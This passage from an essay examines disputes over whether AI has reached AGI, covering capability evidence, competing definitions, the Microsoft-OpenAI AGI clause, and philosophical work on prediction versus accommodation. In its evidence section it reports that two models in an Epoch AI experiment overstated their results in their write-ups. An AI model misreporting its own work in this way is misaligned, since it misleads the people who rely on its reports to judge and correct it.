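The reply's claim that language models struggle with long-horizon reasoning is out of date as a general statement about current systems. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in November 2026 that the best public models succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. These were largely software tasks with answers METR could check, so they do not establish how well models do on other kinds of long work.

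The reply also plays down AI's mathematical results, saying that the open problems solved by early 2026 may have been more obscure than deep, and that the models had mainly searched and recombined known techniques. The claim about obscurity no longer holds. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, from December 2026, the LessWrong writer djbinder ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results. Roitblat's 2025 claim that models could not solve insight problems without a known answer no longer holds either. The claim about recombination is harder to assess, because human mathematicians also recombine known techniques and the reply does not say what more a proof would have to do.

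The charge of inconsistency has held up better. *Humanity's First Exam*, which Google researchers published in November 2026, has 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, but the average fell to 86% when they had to answer each question and its close variants correctly on every attempt. Most of the errors involved visual perception. A single score doesn't show how often systems that can prove hard theorems still get wrong what most people would get right.

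Some evidence also suggests that models depend on people to evaluate and correct their work. The research group Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that two models had failed to invent a training method as good as a recent human one, despite thousands of dollars of experiments. One achieved 15% of the human method's gain and the other 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the human method.

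The reply's weakest evidence is economic. The reply cites an estimate that AI would raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years, and a finding that only a minority of firms had seen meaningful returns. The first is a forecast for a decade that has barely begun. As for the second, returns depend on how quickly firms reorganise their work as well as on what the systems can do, so even very capable AI could produce poor returns.

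### How thermometers and temperature corrected each other

People who use tests to learn what intelligence is, and use their idea of intelligence to judge those tests, may seem to be arguing in a circle. Scientists once had the same problem with temperature. To check whether mercury expands evenly as it warms, they needed to know the true temperature at each point, which required a thermometer that someone had already checked.

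In his 2004 book *Inventing Temperature*, the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes how they solved this problem. The earliest instruments had no numbers, and people trusted them because they mostly agreed with the bodily sense of hot and cold. People could then use the instruments to correct that sense. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the instrument showed no difference, so people concluded that the sensation was wrong.

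Makers put numbers on thermometers by marking the freezing and boiling points of water and dividing the space between them evenly, but thermometers with different liquids then disagreed between those points. When a mercury thermometer read 50 degrees, an alcohol one read about 44 and a water one about 26. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault found a way to choose among types of thermometer without knowing the true temperature. He tested whether thermometers of the same type still agreed with one another when he varied details that should not matter. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely even when he filled them with air at different densities, so he preferred air.

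Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. At each stage, people start with a standard they know is imperfect, use it to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. The process isn't circular, because an instrument's readings can conflict with each other and with those of other instruments, regardless of what anyone wants.

Regnault's check applies quite directly to AI. Telling a model to use slang should not change its intelligence much, but it did change the model's success in the Turing test. When people corrected their sense of hot and cold, they did so case by case and never decided that ice was hotter than fire. A critic's new criterion for general intelligence should likewise preserve the clear cases, including ordinary adults and excluding pocket calculators.

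The comparison has weaknesses. Regnault's check finds instruments that disagree, but several versions of a test can agree and all measure the wrong thing. Physicists eventually developed a theory of heat that explained what their thermometers had been measuring, and researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence. Some people who judge AGI claims also have a reputation or a company that depends on whether a particular system qualifies, while Regnault had no such stake in the temperature of a particular object.

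### What a critic of a passed test owes

Someone who calls a test poor after a system has passed it should be able to produce either an objection made before the pass or new evidence that the system lacks the ability it was meant to measure. Block's remarks on gullible judges are a good example of an earlier objection. To be useful, an earlier objection must also describe a particular way to pass without the ability, so that someone can check whether the system used it. Objections that apply to every possible test of behaviour always predate the pass, but they are not evidence about whether this system passed in the way the critic describes.

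Other good objections come late because people hadn't noticed their own assumptions. The 2026 essay *Summits and Goalposts* gives an example from a class on friendship with chatbots. When the class discussed AI companions, a student who had close friends known only through text realised that those friendships had always included an unspoken expectation that the friends would meet if one travelled near the other. The student had never needed to state this condition before, and had not invented it to exclude chatbots. The essay asks critics in this position to give a positive account of what is missing, build a way to measure it and make new predictions.

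Critics who rely on a measured deficit also have to drop that argument when the deficit disappears. Quattrociocchi and his co-authors could cite models' weakness on long tasks in February 2026 but not in November. They can still cite inconsistent answers to easy questions, but if models become consistent too, they will have to find another deficit or concede the point.

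## The case against having one AGI threshold at all

Both sides of the dispute over the *Nature* article mostly assume that a system either is AGI or isn't, and that enough evidence would show which. Other researchers think evidence cannot settle the dispute, because people with different definitions are measuring different things. They see no reason to expect a single point at which AI becomes AGI.

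Reporters who covered the release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 gave OpenAI's definition of AGI in two ways. *'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) used the charter's wording about economically valuable work. *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) described AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A system could be smarter than most people and still do little of the world's work, perhaps because customers did not trust it. Greg Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" at the briefing, according to a New Stack article quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

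### Judging a concept by its usefulness

In 1950 the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described how scientists replace a vague everyday concept with a sharper one that serves a particular purpose. He called this explication, and one of his examples was the word "fish". People once used it for any animal that lived in water, including whales. Zoologists narrowed it to cold-blooded animals with gills because these animals have much more in common, so zoologists can make more generalizations about them.

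Carnap wanted a replacement concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful (able to support many general statements) and as simple as those aims allow. He did not think the replacement could be true or false, because the old concept is too vague for there to be a right answer. Evidence still matters, since zoologists revising the concept of fish had to find out what animals with gills have in common. But they could not decide from evidence alone whether to group animals by anatomy or by habitat, and someone drafting rules for whaling and fishing might sensibly have kept the old concept.

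A critic who says that a test was inaccurate needs evidence about the test, but one who proposes a new concept of AGI needs to explain what the concept is for and why it serves that purpose better than the old one. The second critic should also admit that the machine met the old concept, just as zoologists who classified whales as mammals still agreed that whales live in water. The purpose also affects how high the threshold should be. Aguilera Briones points out that false alarms are tolerable if the threshold is meant to trigger protective action early, but not if it is meant to settle a public claim that AGI has arrived.

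In 1956 another philosopher, W. B. Gallie, gave a reason to doubt that everyone would accept the same replacement. He called concepts such as art and democracy "essentially contested" because people who understand them perfectly well still disagree about what they cover. These words praise as well as describe, so an argument about what counts as art is partly an argument about what deserves admiration. Aguilera Briones thinks "intelligence" has several of the features Gallie listed, but doesn't decide whether it has them all.

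Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, make a similar argument about AGI and point to the value judgments inside particular definitions. An economic definition treats unpaid work as less important. Google DeepMind's researchers left out physical tasks without explaining why, although such tasks are no harder to test. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls that common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. That lowered the bar, whether one sees the change as a clearer focus on cognition or as an escape from a hard problem.

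A concept that involves value judgments can still have thresholds. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors give health as another concept that is both descriptive and evaluative, yet doctors diagnose diabetes from a blood-sugar level without first agreeing on what health is. They can do this because they have a definite purpose, deciding whom to treat.

### What three definitions measure

In 2023 Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed *Levels of AGI*, which grades systems by performance. Above "no AI", the levels are emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. A competent system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, an expert one reaches the 90th percentile and a virtuoso the 99th. The proposal grades breadth separately, so a chess program can be superhuman but narrow. Morris and her colleagues rated ChatGPT and a few other systems of the time as emerging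 AGI. Scientific American notes that they did not specify which tasks to use, how many tasks make a system general or how to measure the human level. The scale also still contains a threshold, since its "competent AGI" level matches most earlier ideas of AGI.

*A Definition of AGI*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues, compares AI systems with a well-educated adult across a profile of mental abilities. It starts from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from the results of many human ability tests. The paper divides cognition into ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception, adapts human tests for each, and weights them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The gaps were uneven, with a particularly serious one in storing long-term memories.

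Weighting the domains equally is a choice to favour breadth. A system with full marks in nine domains and none in the tenth would score 90%, and so would a system with 90% in every domain, although only the first would be unable to do something most people can. When a session ends, Astra loses what it learned, so it would probably still be marked down for memory however many theorems it proved. Tests that psychologists validated on people also may not measure the same abilities in machines, which was Roitblat's worry about vocabulary tests.

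OpenAI's charter defines AGI by the work a system can do. Aguilera Briones finds that this definition leaves open which occupations count, how good the work must be, how much supervision the system may have and how much the system may cost. A firm might replace its staff with a cheap system even if it reasons worse than they do. A system might also match people at many things nobody pays for.

Suppose a model writes, programs and reasons as well as most professionals, but forgets everything after each session and costs more per hour than the staff it would replace. It could reach the competent level on DeepMind's scale if the evaluators chose suitable tasks. It would not meet the definition by Hendrycks and his co-authors because it keeps no memory between sessions. Whether it met the definition in OpenAI's charter would depend on whether cost counts. If it does, a price cut could make the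 model AGI without changing its abilities.

### Measuring breadth without a theory of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would avoid the dispute by dropping intelligence as the yardstick. They found that models with higher ARC-AGI scores did not necessarily rank higher in a public comparison based on users' preferences. This is only moderate evidence against intelligence tests, because users may prefer an answer for its style, as judges did in the Turing test. Dhar and her co-authors propose measuring generality directly, as average performance:

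> Generality of a model = the average of f(t) over tasks t drawn from Q

Here f(t) is the model's success on a task, from 0 to 1, and Q specifies how often each kind of task comes up. Choosing Q brings back the old disagreement, because a model that scores 0.9 on office tasks and 0.3 on physical ones has a generality of 0.84 if a tenth of the tasks are physical, but 0.60 if half are.

Dhar and her co-authors recognise that an average can hide whether a model fails on easy tasks or only on the hardest, so they add a second measure: 1 divided by the spread of the model's successes along a scale of difficulty. A model that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 2 and at nothing harder scores about 1.2. One that succeeds at everything up to difficulty 10 scores only about 0.11, though it can do everything the first model can and much more. The measure may capture how predictable a model is,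 but it cannot replace a decision about which abilities matter.

### Who may set, certify and revise a definition

If evidence cannot determine which definition of AGI to use, it matters who chooses it. Aguilera Briones offers a framework for examining definitions on the assumption that their purpose is to settle public claims about AGI. Each definition is scored low, partial or high on five criteria. The three definitions above scored as follows.

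| Criterion | *Levels of AGI* | Hendrycks and colleagues | OpenAI's charter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test whose outcome competent people would agree on | Partial | High | Partial |
| Breadth that nobody can adjust to suit a system | High | High | Partial |
| A clear position on whether AGI must be autonomous | High | Partial | Partial |
| A precise standard of comparison | Partial | High | Partial |
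| Stable rules over time | Partial | Partial | Partial |

The last row bears most directly on goalpost moving. A definition scores high only if its proponents fix the threshold in advance, record any changes, apply them only to future results and keep earlier results interpretable. None of the definitions that Aguilera Briones scored met all four conditions. The three in the table have no fixed rules for some later choices, such as how to weight the ten domains or update the list of occupations, so people could still change the criterion after seeing a result. Chollet's definition, which is based on learning efficiency, fell short because scores on the first two versions of the ARC-AGI puzzles are not directly comparable, although the designers justified the second version publicly and applied it only to future results.

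A separate audit records who wrote the criterion, who gains from the verdict, who certifies that a system has met it, whether outsiders can check or appeal, and who may revise it and what they must disclose. OpenAI wrote the definition in its charter and controls revisions internally. Hendrycks and his co-authors took their theory from outside AI, but they chose the weights and adapted the tests themselves. Aguilera Briones does not treat a stake in the verdict as proof that a definition is wrong.

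The scores are tentative. Aguilera Briones wrote the criteria, chose the definitions and did all the scoring, and acknowledges that nobody has tested whether independent scorers would agree. Aguilera Briones also discloses that they would benefit professionally if institutions adopted the framework. The audit is less exposed to these problems than the scores, because anyone can check who wrote a definition and who has the power to change it.

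### The view that AGI is not a milestone

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton University object to the threshold for a different reason. In their 2025 essay *AGI is not a milestone*, they argue that no level of capability will bring sudden economic effects, because people take a long time to adopt new technologies and reorganise their work around them. They contrast AGI with nuclear weapons, whose power was obvious from the first explosion. If AGI is defined by its economic effects, nobody can tell on the day of release whether a model qualifies, while a model could meet a definition based on ability without anything else changing that day. Either way, a business or a government cannot work out what to do from an announcement that AGI has been reached.

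This argument is more convincing about productivity than about danger. A hacker with a capable model does not have to wait for firms to reorganise, and a developer can use a model in its own research before anyone else has access. But these examples do not require a threshold for AGI, because they concern particular abilities, and a system might have one of them while failing every definition of general intelligence.

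### The Microsoft and OpenAI clause

People who write contracts and laws still have to specify when an obligation begins or ends. The computer scientist Pei Wang told Scientific American that it was "simply impossible" to build a regulation that fits all the definitions of AGI. Drafters can instead choose one definition for one purpose, as Microsoft and OpenAI did for several years.

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract defined AGI in almost the same words as OpenAI's charter, according to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), a news item on the exhibits in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman. Microsoft stood to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, as Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. TechRadar reports that only OpenAI could declare that AGI had been achieved.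 OpenAI therefore had a financial reason to declare it early, while Microsoft had a reason to want a demanding definition.

A December 2024 report in The Information, which Willison quotes, described a more exact test in a 2023 agreement. Under that test, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. In Carnap's terms, the test was more exact but less similar to the old concept. A narrow system that was extremely good at selling advertisements might qualify, while a system as versatile as a person might not if competitors gave similar ones away. The test was also not fully exact, because the companies could have disagreed about whether a system was able to generate the profits.

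In October, Microsoft (2025) announced a new agreement under which an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. After verification, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft, and Microsoft would lose access to confidential research methods if that access had not already expired in 2030. Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products until 2032 in either case. OpenAI, which had the most to gain from a declaration, could therefore no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI. But the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply, so experts with different definitions could have examined the same system and disagreed. The Decoder points out that Altman had called AGI "not a super useful term" only that August.

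In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that the contractual definition and the process had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced an amendment that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive until 2032. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". OpenAI mentioned neither AGI nor the panel in the announcement, and Willison inferred that the clause no longer applied. In September, according to an article Siegler quotes, Brockman told reporters that AGI was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

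The companies did not explain the change, so it does not prove that they had found the trigger unworkable. But it made declaring AGI much less consequential. Under the October terms, a formal declaration would have gone to the panel, with OpenAI's payments at stake. By September, Brockman could say he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI and leave users to decide whether Astra qualified, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

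AGI still has a legal role in OpenAI's restructuring. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained several concessions from the company. One requires directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, when they make decisions about safety and security. The lack of an exact definition does less harm here, because AGI is part of a purpose and does not determine when anything happens.

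The amended contract with Microsoft uses dates and a payment cap, which people can apply without a theory of intelligence. Dates work for dividing money, but a safety rule cannot rely on them because nobody knows in advance when a model will become dangerous. The rule needs a trigger based on capability, though that capability can be much narrower than AGI. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's release for more safety testing after determining that the model could reach the critical cybersecurity threshold in its safety policy.

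A narrower trigger can still move if nobody defines it beforehand. According to The Decoder, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, aim to develop a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and plan to define what that means when they get there. If they write the definition after seeing what their system can do, they can fit it to the result.

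## Why a claim fixed before the result can deserve more credit

Philosophers have disagreed since the 1840s about whether fitting a definition to a known result makes the definition any worse, though they have mostly argued about scientific theories. A theory predicts a result if its author fixed the theory without using that result, and accommodates the result if the author built the theory to fit it. Predictivism is the view that a result supports a theory more when the theory predicted it.

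If predictivism is right, someone who named a criterion for AGI before any system met it has an advantage over someone who chose one after seeing the scores. If it is wrong, people should judge a criterion only by the reasons for it, no matter when a critic proposed it.

### Whewell against Mill

The dispute grew out of a worry that people could adjust almost any theory to fit the known facts. Critics raised this objection against David Hartley, who proposed in 1749 that a subtle fluid in the brain and nerves carries vibrations, and used it to explain sleep, memory, paralysis and sexual desire, as the philosopher Eric Barnes recounts in *The Paradox of Predictivism*. Light waves were as invisible as Hartley's fluid, but the wave theory of light made a successful prediction, which Hartley's theory had not. Augustin Fresnel entered the wave theory in a competition at the French Academy in 1819.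 Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that it implied a bright spot at the centre of the shadow of a small round disk, which seemed absurd. Another scientist, Arago, did the experiment and found the spot.

The Cambridge scholar William Whewell thought correct predictions of surprising results carried special weight because a theory could not make them by chance. John Stuart Mill disagreed, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018). He wrote in 1843 that such predictions were "well calculated to impress the ignorant vulgar", and he found it strange that scientific thinkers should attach much importance to them.

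John Maynard Keynes sided with Mill in 1921, but he also explained why prediction seems special. People who propose a hypothesis before seeing the data usually have some other reason for it, so both that reason and the data support it, whereas a hypothesis made up to fit the data has only the data to support it. Keynes thought that proposing a hypothesis first adds nothing if it was only a guess.

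Barnes illustrates the intuition that timing matters with two financial advisers who can each explain five years of price changes in detail. One gave the explanation before the five years began and the other gave it afterwards. Many people would hire the first. But both explanations fit the same prices, and it seems odd that the support for a theory should depend on facts about its author's life. Someone who found the two explanations without dates could surely still compare them. Barnes calls this clash of intuitions the paradox of predictivism.

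### Versions of predictivism

Philosophers have made the paradox less severe by distinguishing strong from weak predictivism. The strong view holds that prediction is better in itself. The weak view holds that it is a sign of something else that makes a theory more likely to be true. Similarly, a queue outside a restaurant is a sign of good food, but a customer who has already eaten there can ignore it. Dellsén (2025), in *An Epistemic Advantage of Accommodation over Prediction*, objects that the strong view gives how a theory originated a mysterious importance that no current account of justification includes. The weak view has much wider support.

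Predictivists also disagree about whether prediction always has the advantage (global predictivism) or has it only in some circumstances (local predictivism). The global view looks too strong. Someone who calculates a class's average mark from the students' marks has built the claim to fit the data, but nobody would doubt the average for that reason.

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a result new. On the temporal account, a theory predicts a result only if nobody knew the result when the author proposed the theory. On the use-based account, a theory can also predict a known result, as long as the author did not use that result to build the theory. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury strayed from its expected path when Einstein explained this with general relativity. Philosophers often still count the explanation as a prediction, because Einstein seems not to have built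 the theory around Mercury. Most now prefer the use-based account, though it is less practical, because finding out what an author had in mind is much harder than checking a date.

The difference matters for AGI because publication dates can mislead in both directions. Hendrycks and his co-authors published their definition after GPT-4's abilities were well known, but its ten domains come from an older psychological theory, not from GPT-4's scores. A reader can't tell from the date whether those scores influenced the choice of equal weights.

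A claim can also appear to precede a result that the person making it already knows. Douglas and Magnus (2013), in *State of the field*, imagine a scientist who secretly gathers evidence, alters her theory to fit it, and then publicly "predicts" what she has already found. An AI developer could do the same by announcing a criterion for AGI that its own unreleased model already meets. The announcement would precede every public result, but the developer would have taken no risk.

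### Maher's coin

In *Prediction, Accommodation, and the Logic of Discovery*, Patrick Maher (1988) uses a coin example to explain how prediction could matter. The coin seems normal, and 99 tosses fall in what looks like a random order. One person, the accommodator, records these results, reads them back, and adds that the next toss will be heads. In a separate case, another person, the predictor, writes down 100 results before anyone tosses the coin. The first 99 tosses match the list, which gives heads for the 100th.

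Maher asked people how likely the 100th toss was to land heads. They answered about one half in the accommodator's case and close to certain in the predictor's. Yet both people have put forward the same list, and the same 99 tosses agree with it. In symbols:

> T: the complete list of 100 results, ending in heads
> E: the first 99 tosses, which fell as T states
> O: the person who produced T had used E
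> Predictivism: P(T | E and not-O) > P(T | E and O)

The last line means that T is more probable, given E, if its author did not use E than if its author did. Maher derives this from what each case reveals about the person's method. To keep the mathematics simple, he assumes that a method is either completely reliable or no better than guessing. Suppose an observer starts out thinking there is only one chance in a billion that a given person can reliably foresee coin tosses. The reasoning then goes as follows:

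1. A predictor with a reliable method would certainly get all 99 tosses right. A guesser would do so with probability (1/2)^99, or about 1 in 634 billion billion billion.
2. The likelihood ratio in favour of a reliable method is therefore 2^99. Multiplying the starting odds of 1 to a billion by this figure gives odds of about 634 billion billion to 1 that the predictor has a reliable method.
3. If the method is reliable, the 100th toss will be heads, so the observer should be almost certain of heads.
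4. The accommodator could read back 99 results with or without a reliable method, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The chance of a reliable method stays at one in a billion, and the chance of heads stays a hair above one half.

The result hardly depends on the observer's prior. The observer could start with one chance in a billion billion and still end up nearly certain, because any sensible prior is far larger than (1/2)^99.

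Timing matters here only because the observer does not know how the predictor made the list. If the observer knew that the list came from a random number generator, 99 correct results would be an astonishing coincidence and no evidence about the next toss. If the observer already knew that the method was reliable, the 99 successes would add nothing. Maher therefore defends a weak predictivism, and he considers it a merit of his proof that it shows when the thesis fails. The effect of timing can even reverse. Suppose the experimenter tosses the coin 100 times in secret, then asks for accommodation if the last toss was heads and for prediction otherwise. Learning that someone predicted the tosses is then evidence that the 100th was tails.

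The example also makes prediction look more persuasive than it usually is, because the predictor has 99 successes. With the same starting figure of one in a billion, ten correct tosses would raise the chance of a reliable method to only about one in a million, and it would take 30 to reach even odds. People who forecast what AI will do usually have only a handful of clear results. But a reliable judge of AI is much more plausible than a person who can foresee coin tosses. If an observer gives a forecaster a 20% chance of having a good method, three correct calls on 50-50 questions raise it to about 67%.

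Those figures assume that the observer did not choose the forecaster because of the successes. As Douglas and Magnus report, Barnes imagines a large community of people predicting coin tosses, where someone who succeeds looks more like a lottery winner than an expert. If 1,000 people guess ten tosses each, there is about a 62% chance that at least one gets them all right. With so many people making claims about AGI, some will have named the right obstacle in advance by luck, and others will quote them afterwards.

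Maher thinks chemists reasoned about Dmitri Mendeleev in the same way as his observer. In 1871 Mendeleev arranged the 62 elements of his periodic table by weight, found gaps, and described three missing elements in detail. Chemists were sceptical at first, but after finding two elements that matched his descriptions, they expected to find the third, and did in 1886. Maher argues that the increase from 62 elements to 64 is far too small to explain this change of attitude, so chemists must have been impressed that Mendeleev had predicted the new ones.

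Other scholars doubt that Mendeleev's successful predictions were what persuaded chemists. The Royal Society awarded him its Davy Medal in 1882, before the third predicted element was discovered, but the citation did not mention his predictions. Barnes replied that people do not always state the reasons that moved them. The reviewer of his book *The Paradox of Predictivism* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this reply glib. Douglas and Magnus conclude that the case remains unclear, partly because Mendeleev's table also organised a great deal that chemists already knew. The coin example is better evidence for predictivism than the history, because only the timing changes in it.

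### Other things an early claim may be a sign of

Maher's is one of several weak accounts, which differ about what a successful prediction indicates. Lipton (1998), in *The Philosophy of Science*, uses archery to illustrate a common case for prediction. His elder son hits a bull's-eye on the side of a barn. His younger son shoots at a different barn, then walks up and paints a bull's-eye around the arrow. The younger boy deserves less credit, and accommodation seems to be the same trick.

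Lipton thinks this argument fails as it stands because it confuses the theory with the theorist. Only a scientist who makes a prediction risks embarrassment. But if the known data had been different, they would have refuted a theory built to fit the actual data just as surely as a failed prediction refutes a theory. The scientist would then have built another theory, but the original would still have been refuted.

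The philosopher Roger White improved the archer argument by making it explicitly about the theorist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he starts with a theorist who has selected a theory that fits the data. She may have designed it to fit, or her way of choosing theories may be reliably aimed at the truth, giving her a good chance of finding a true one. The fit is some evidence of good aim if she did not design the theory to fit, but none if she did. Good aim is in turn a reason to believe the theory. White goes further than Maher and calls his view strong predictivism. He argues that even scientists who knew all the evidence would learn something from a successful prediction, because they cannot be entirely sure how reliable their own instruments and principles of reasoning are.

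Lipton's own explanation is that knowing the data in advance can lead scientists to build a worse theory. They want a theory that is simple and also fits varied data, and these aims conflict. If they already know a result, they may "fudge", perhaps without noticing, by adding a complication to capture it. For example, chemists once believed that burning things gave off a substance called phlogiston. When they found that some things gained weight as they burned, a few defenders of the theory proposed that phlogiston had negative weight. A scientist who doesn't know the result has no motive to add such a complication and wouldn't know what to add. Lipton compares this to a medical trial in which the doctor doesn't know which patients received the drug, so the doctor's hopes can't bias the assessment.

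Lipton treats a successful prediction as a sign that nobody forced the theory to fit the result. An evaluator who could see directly that a theory was simple and natural would not need this sign. But authors tend to think their own additions are natural, and outsiders cannot always tell whether they are, so it is still useful to know whether the claim came before the result.

Barnes focuses on the people who endorse a theory rather than the person who built it. He defines an endorsement as a public statement of confidence high enough that the endorser's reputation would gain if the theory's predictions came true. Suppose a respected scientist endorses a theory before anyone has observed one of its consequences. Her confidence suggests that she has background beliefs that support the theory, even if nobody else knows what they are. If the consequence turns out to be true, it supports those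 beliefs as well as the theory. A scientist whose confidence depends on having seen the result gives others no such information. A firm endorsement that succeeds also counts for more than a tentative one.

The argument is weakest where it infers good reasons from confidence. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the endorser may just be more inclined than others to believe the theory, and that scientists have often endorsed theories on what later looked like insufficient evidence. The reviewer finds the rest of the argument, about what to conclude once the prediction has succeeded, much more convincing. The objection is especially strong in a field where people make confident statements about AGI for commercial reasons. An endorsement from someone selling the system is weak evidence about that person's background beliefs until some of the resulting predictions can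 be checked.

Dellsén adds that accommodation can have its own advantage. A scientist who has publicly predicted a result has a motive to manipulate or invent data that match, while one who built the theory after someone else collected the data cannot have faked the data to suit it. Dellsén thinks this is compatible with weak predictivism, since predictive success and accommodation can be signs of different things. A similar worry applies to an AI developer that has promised its next model will pass a named test, because the promise gives the developer a reason to train the model narrowly for that test. Announcing a criterion in advance therefore works best when someone other than the developer runs the test and keeps its questions private.

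### Do ordinary people favour prediction?

Philosophers had long assumed that most people share the intuition about the two advisers, but few had checked. Lipton used to ask audiences at his talks to vote on it. Most voters thought predictions gave more support, and a large minority thought it made no difference.

In *Do people prefer prediction over accommodation?* (2023), Strittmatter, Dewitt and Lagnado ran an experiment with 101 people. Each read about a patient who saw two doctors and took a routine set of 20 tests. One doctor heard the symptoms, diagnosed a made-up disease called Ebrosis, and predicted that tests 2, 7 and 11 would come back positive, which they did. The other doctor heard the same symptoms and saw the same results before diagnosing another made-up disease, Morinus. Half the participants read about the predicting doctor first, and half read about the other doctor first.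 They then rated how likely each diagnosis was and how reliable each doctor was, and explained their answers.

On average, participants rated the predicted diagnosis as slightly more likely, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance on one test and met it on another. They also rated the predicting doctor as more reliable, and that difference was clearer. In their written explanations of how likely each diagnosis was, 29 people favoured prediction, 13 favoured accommodation and 59 had no preference, mostly because the two doctors had the same evidence.

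Of the 29 who favoured prediction, 25 inferred something good about the doctor, such as greater knowledge or experience. Maher and White reason in roughly the same way. Several of the 13 on the other side suspected the predicting doctor of confirmation bias, meaning that he had made up his mind and then looked for support. He could not have influenced which tests the patient in this story took, but critics of AI who commit themselves early may well interpret later results in their own favour.

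The experiment used one story with a single successful prediction, and one researcher sorted all the written answers. Participants also saw both doctors together, so the successful prediction may have made the test results seem more meaningful in general and raised confidence in the other diagnosis too. The experiment is tentative evidence that people favour prediction, and much better evidence that they disagree about it. Someone who accuses a critic of moving the goalposts therefore can't assume that listeners agree that timing matters.

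### From theories to criteria

A criterion for AGI is a condition, not a theory, but anyone who proposes one claims that it separates general systems from the rest, and that claim can be right or wrong. The terms of the debate therefore apply as follows, where C is the criterion.

| In the debate about theories | In the debate about AGI |
|---|---|
| The theory | C separates general systems from others |
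| The evidence | Which known systems pass C, compared with which of them are general |
| Prediction | Someone backed C without using those results |
| Accommodation | Someone chose C so that it would sort the known systems correctly |
| The 100th toss | The next system to take the test |

Scientists could see whether the shadow had a bright spot, but nobody can directly observe whether a system is general. People have to judge that by some means other than C. If they call a system general only because it passed C, the pass has not tested C. Deep Blue was an easy case because it plainly could do nothing except play chess.

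Suppose a critic says that only a general system could pass a certain law exam. A language model later passes, and the critic denies that it is general. These claims can't both be true now that the model has passed, so even an observer with no opinion about the model can conclude that the critic was wrong about either the exam or the model. The conflict is milder if the critic had said only that passing would be good evidence of generality, since good evidence sometimes misleads.

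If the critic's verdict on the model is right, then on Maher's account the exam's failure as a criterion lowers the chance that the critic has a reliable method for choosing criteria. That gives us less reason to trust the critic's next criterion, say original research. The new criterion gives the correct answer about every known system, but this doesn't restore the lost credit, because the critic knew those answers when choosing it. Anyone could find a task that ordinary adults can do or learn and that today's models cannot, just as anyone could read back 99 tosses. The critic can regain credit only if the criterion also gives correct answers about systems that do not yet exist.

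White's account leads to the same discount, but his archer also suggests how a critic might reduce it. An archer who misses can work out why and adjust, and a critic can likewise explain what made the exam misleading. If the critic explains that models had trained on thousands of similar questions, and the new criterion uses problems unlike anything in the training data, the critic has changed the method that failed, and an observer has less reason to expect the same mistake. A critic who offers no explanation gives the observer no reason to think the method has improved.

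On Lipton's account, the new criterion itself is suspect, and a reader can partly check it by looking for conditions that serve only to exclude the system that has just passed. The demand that a machine use no more energy and space than a human is a likely example. "Can learn an unfamiliar game quickly" is much simpler, and someone might have proposed it before any language model existed. A plain criterion proposed after the result therefore fares best on Lipton's account. The original law exam may still have been the wrong criterion, even if it was free of fudging.

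On Barnes's account, a failed criterion casts doubt on the particular beliefs behind it. Hofstadter's guess about chess relied on Hearst's view that a program would have to perceive the board as experts do. Deep Blue's success counted against that view, and should have reduced confidence in any other criterion that assumed machines must do a task the way humans do, no matter who proposed it or when. It left criteria based on different beliefs, such as one about learning speed, largely unaffected. Because Hofstadter offered his guess tentatively, it was a weak endorsement, and his reputation as a judge of criteria should have suffered less than if he had staked money on it.

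Barnes's approach also answers critics who point out that they did not invent the test they have abandoned. Anyone who publicly relied on the Turing test for years endorsed it, so its failure counts against their judgement too, though not against the judgement of people who never relied on it.

A critic's record of dated criteria is more useful for AGI than it would be in a field like optics. Researchers have no agreed theory of intelligence from which to derive a criterion, so a proposal often depends on its author's sense of which tasks are hard for the right reasons. Outsiders cannot inspect that sense directly and can only see how well it has done before. Keynes would ignore the record and ask what reasons support the new criterion. That is good advice where people can examine the reasons fully, and every weak predictivist would accept it there.

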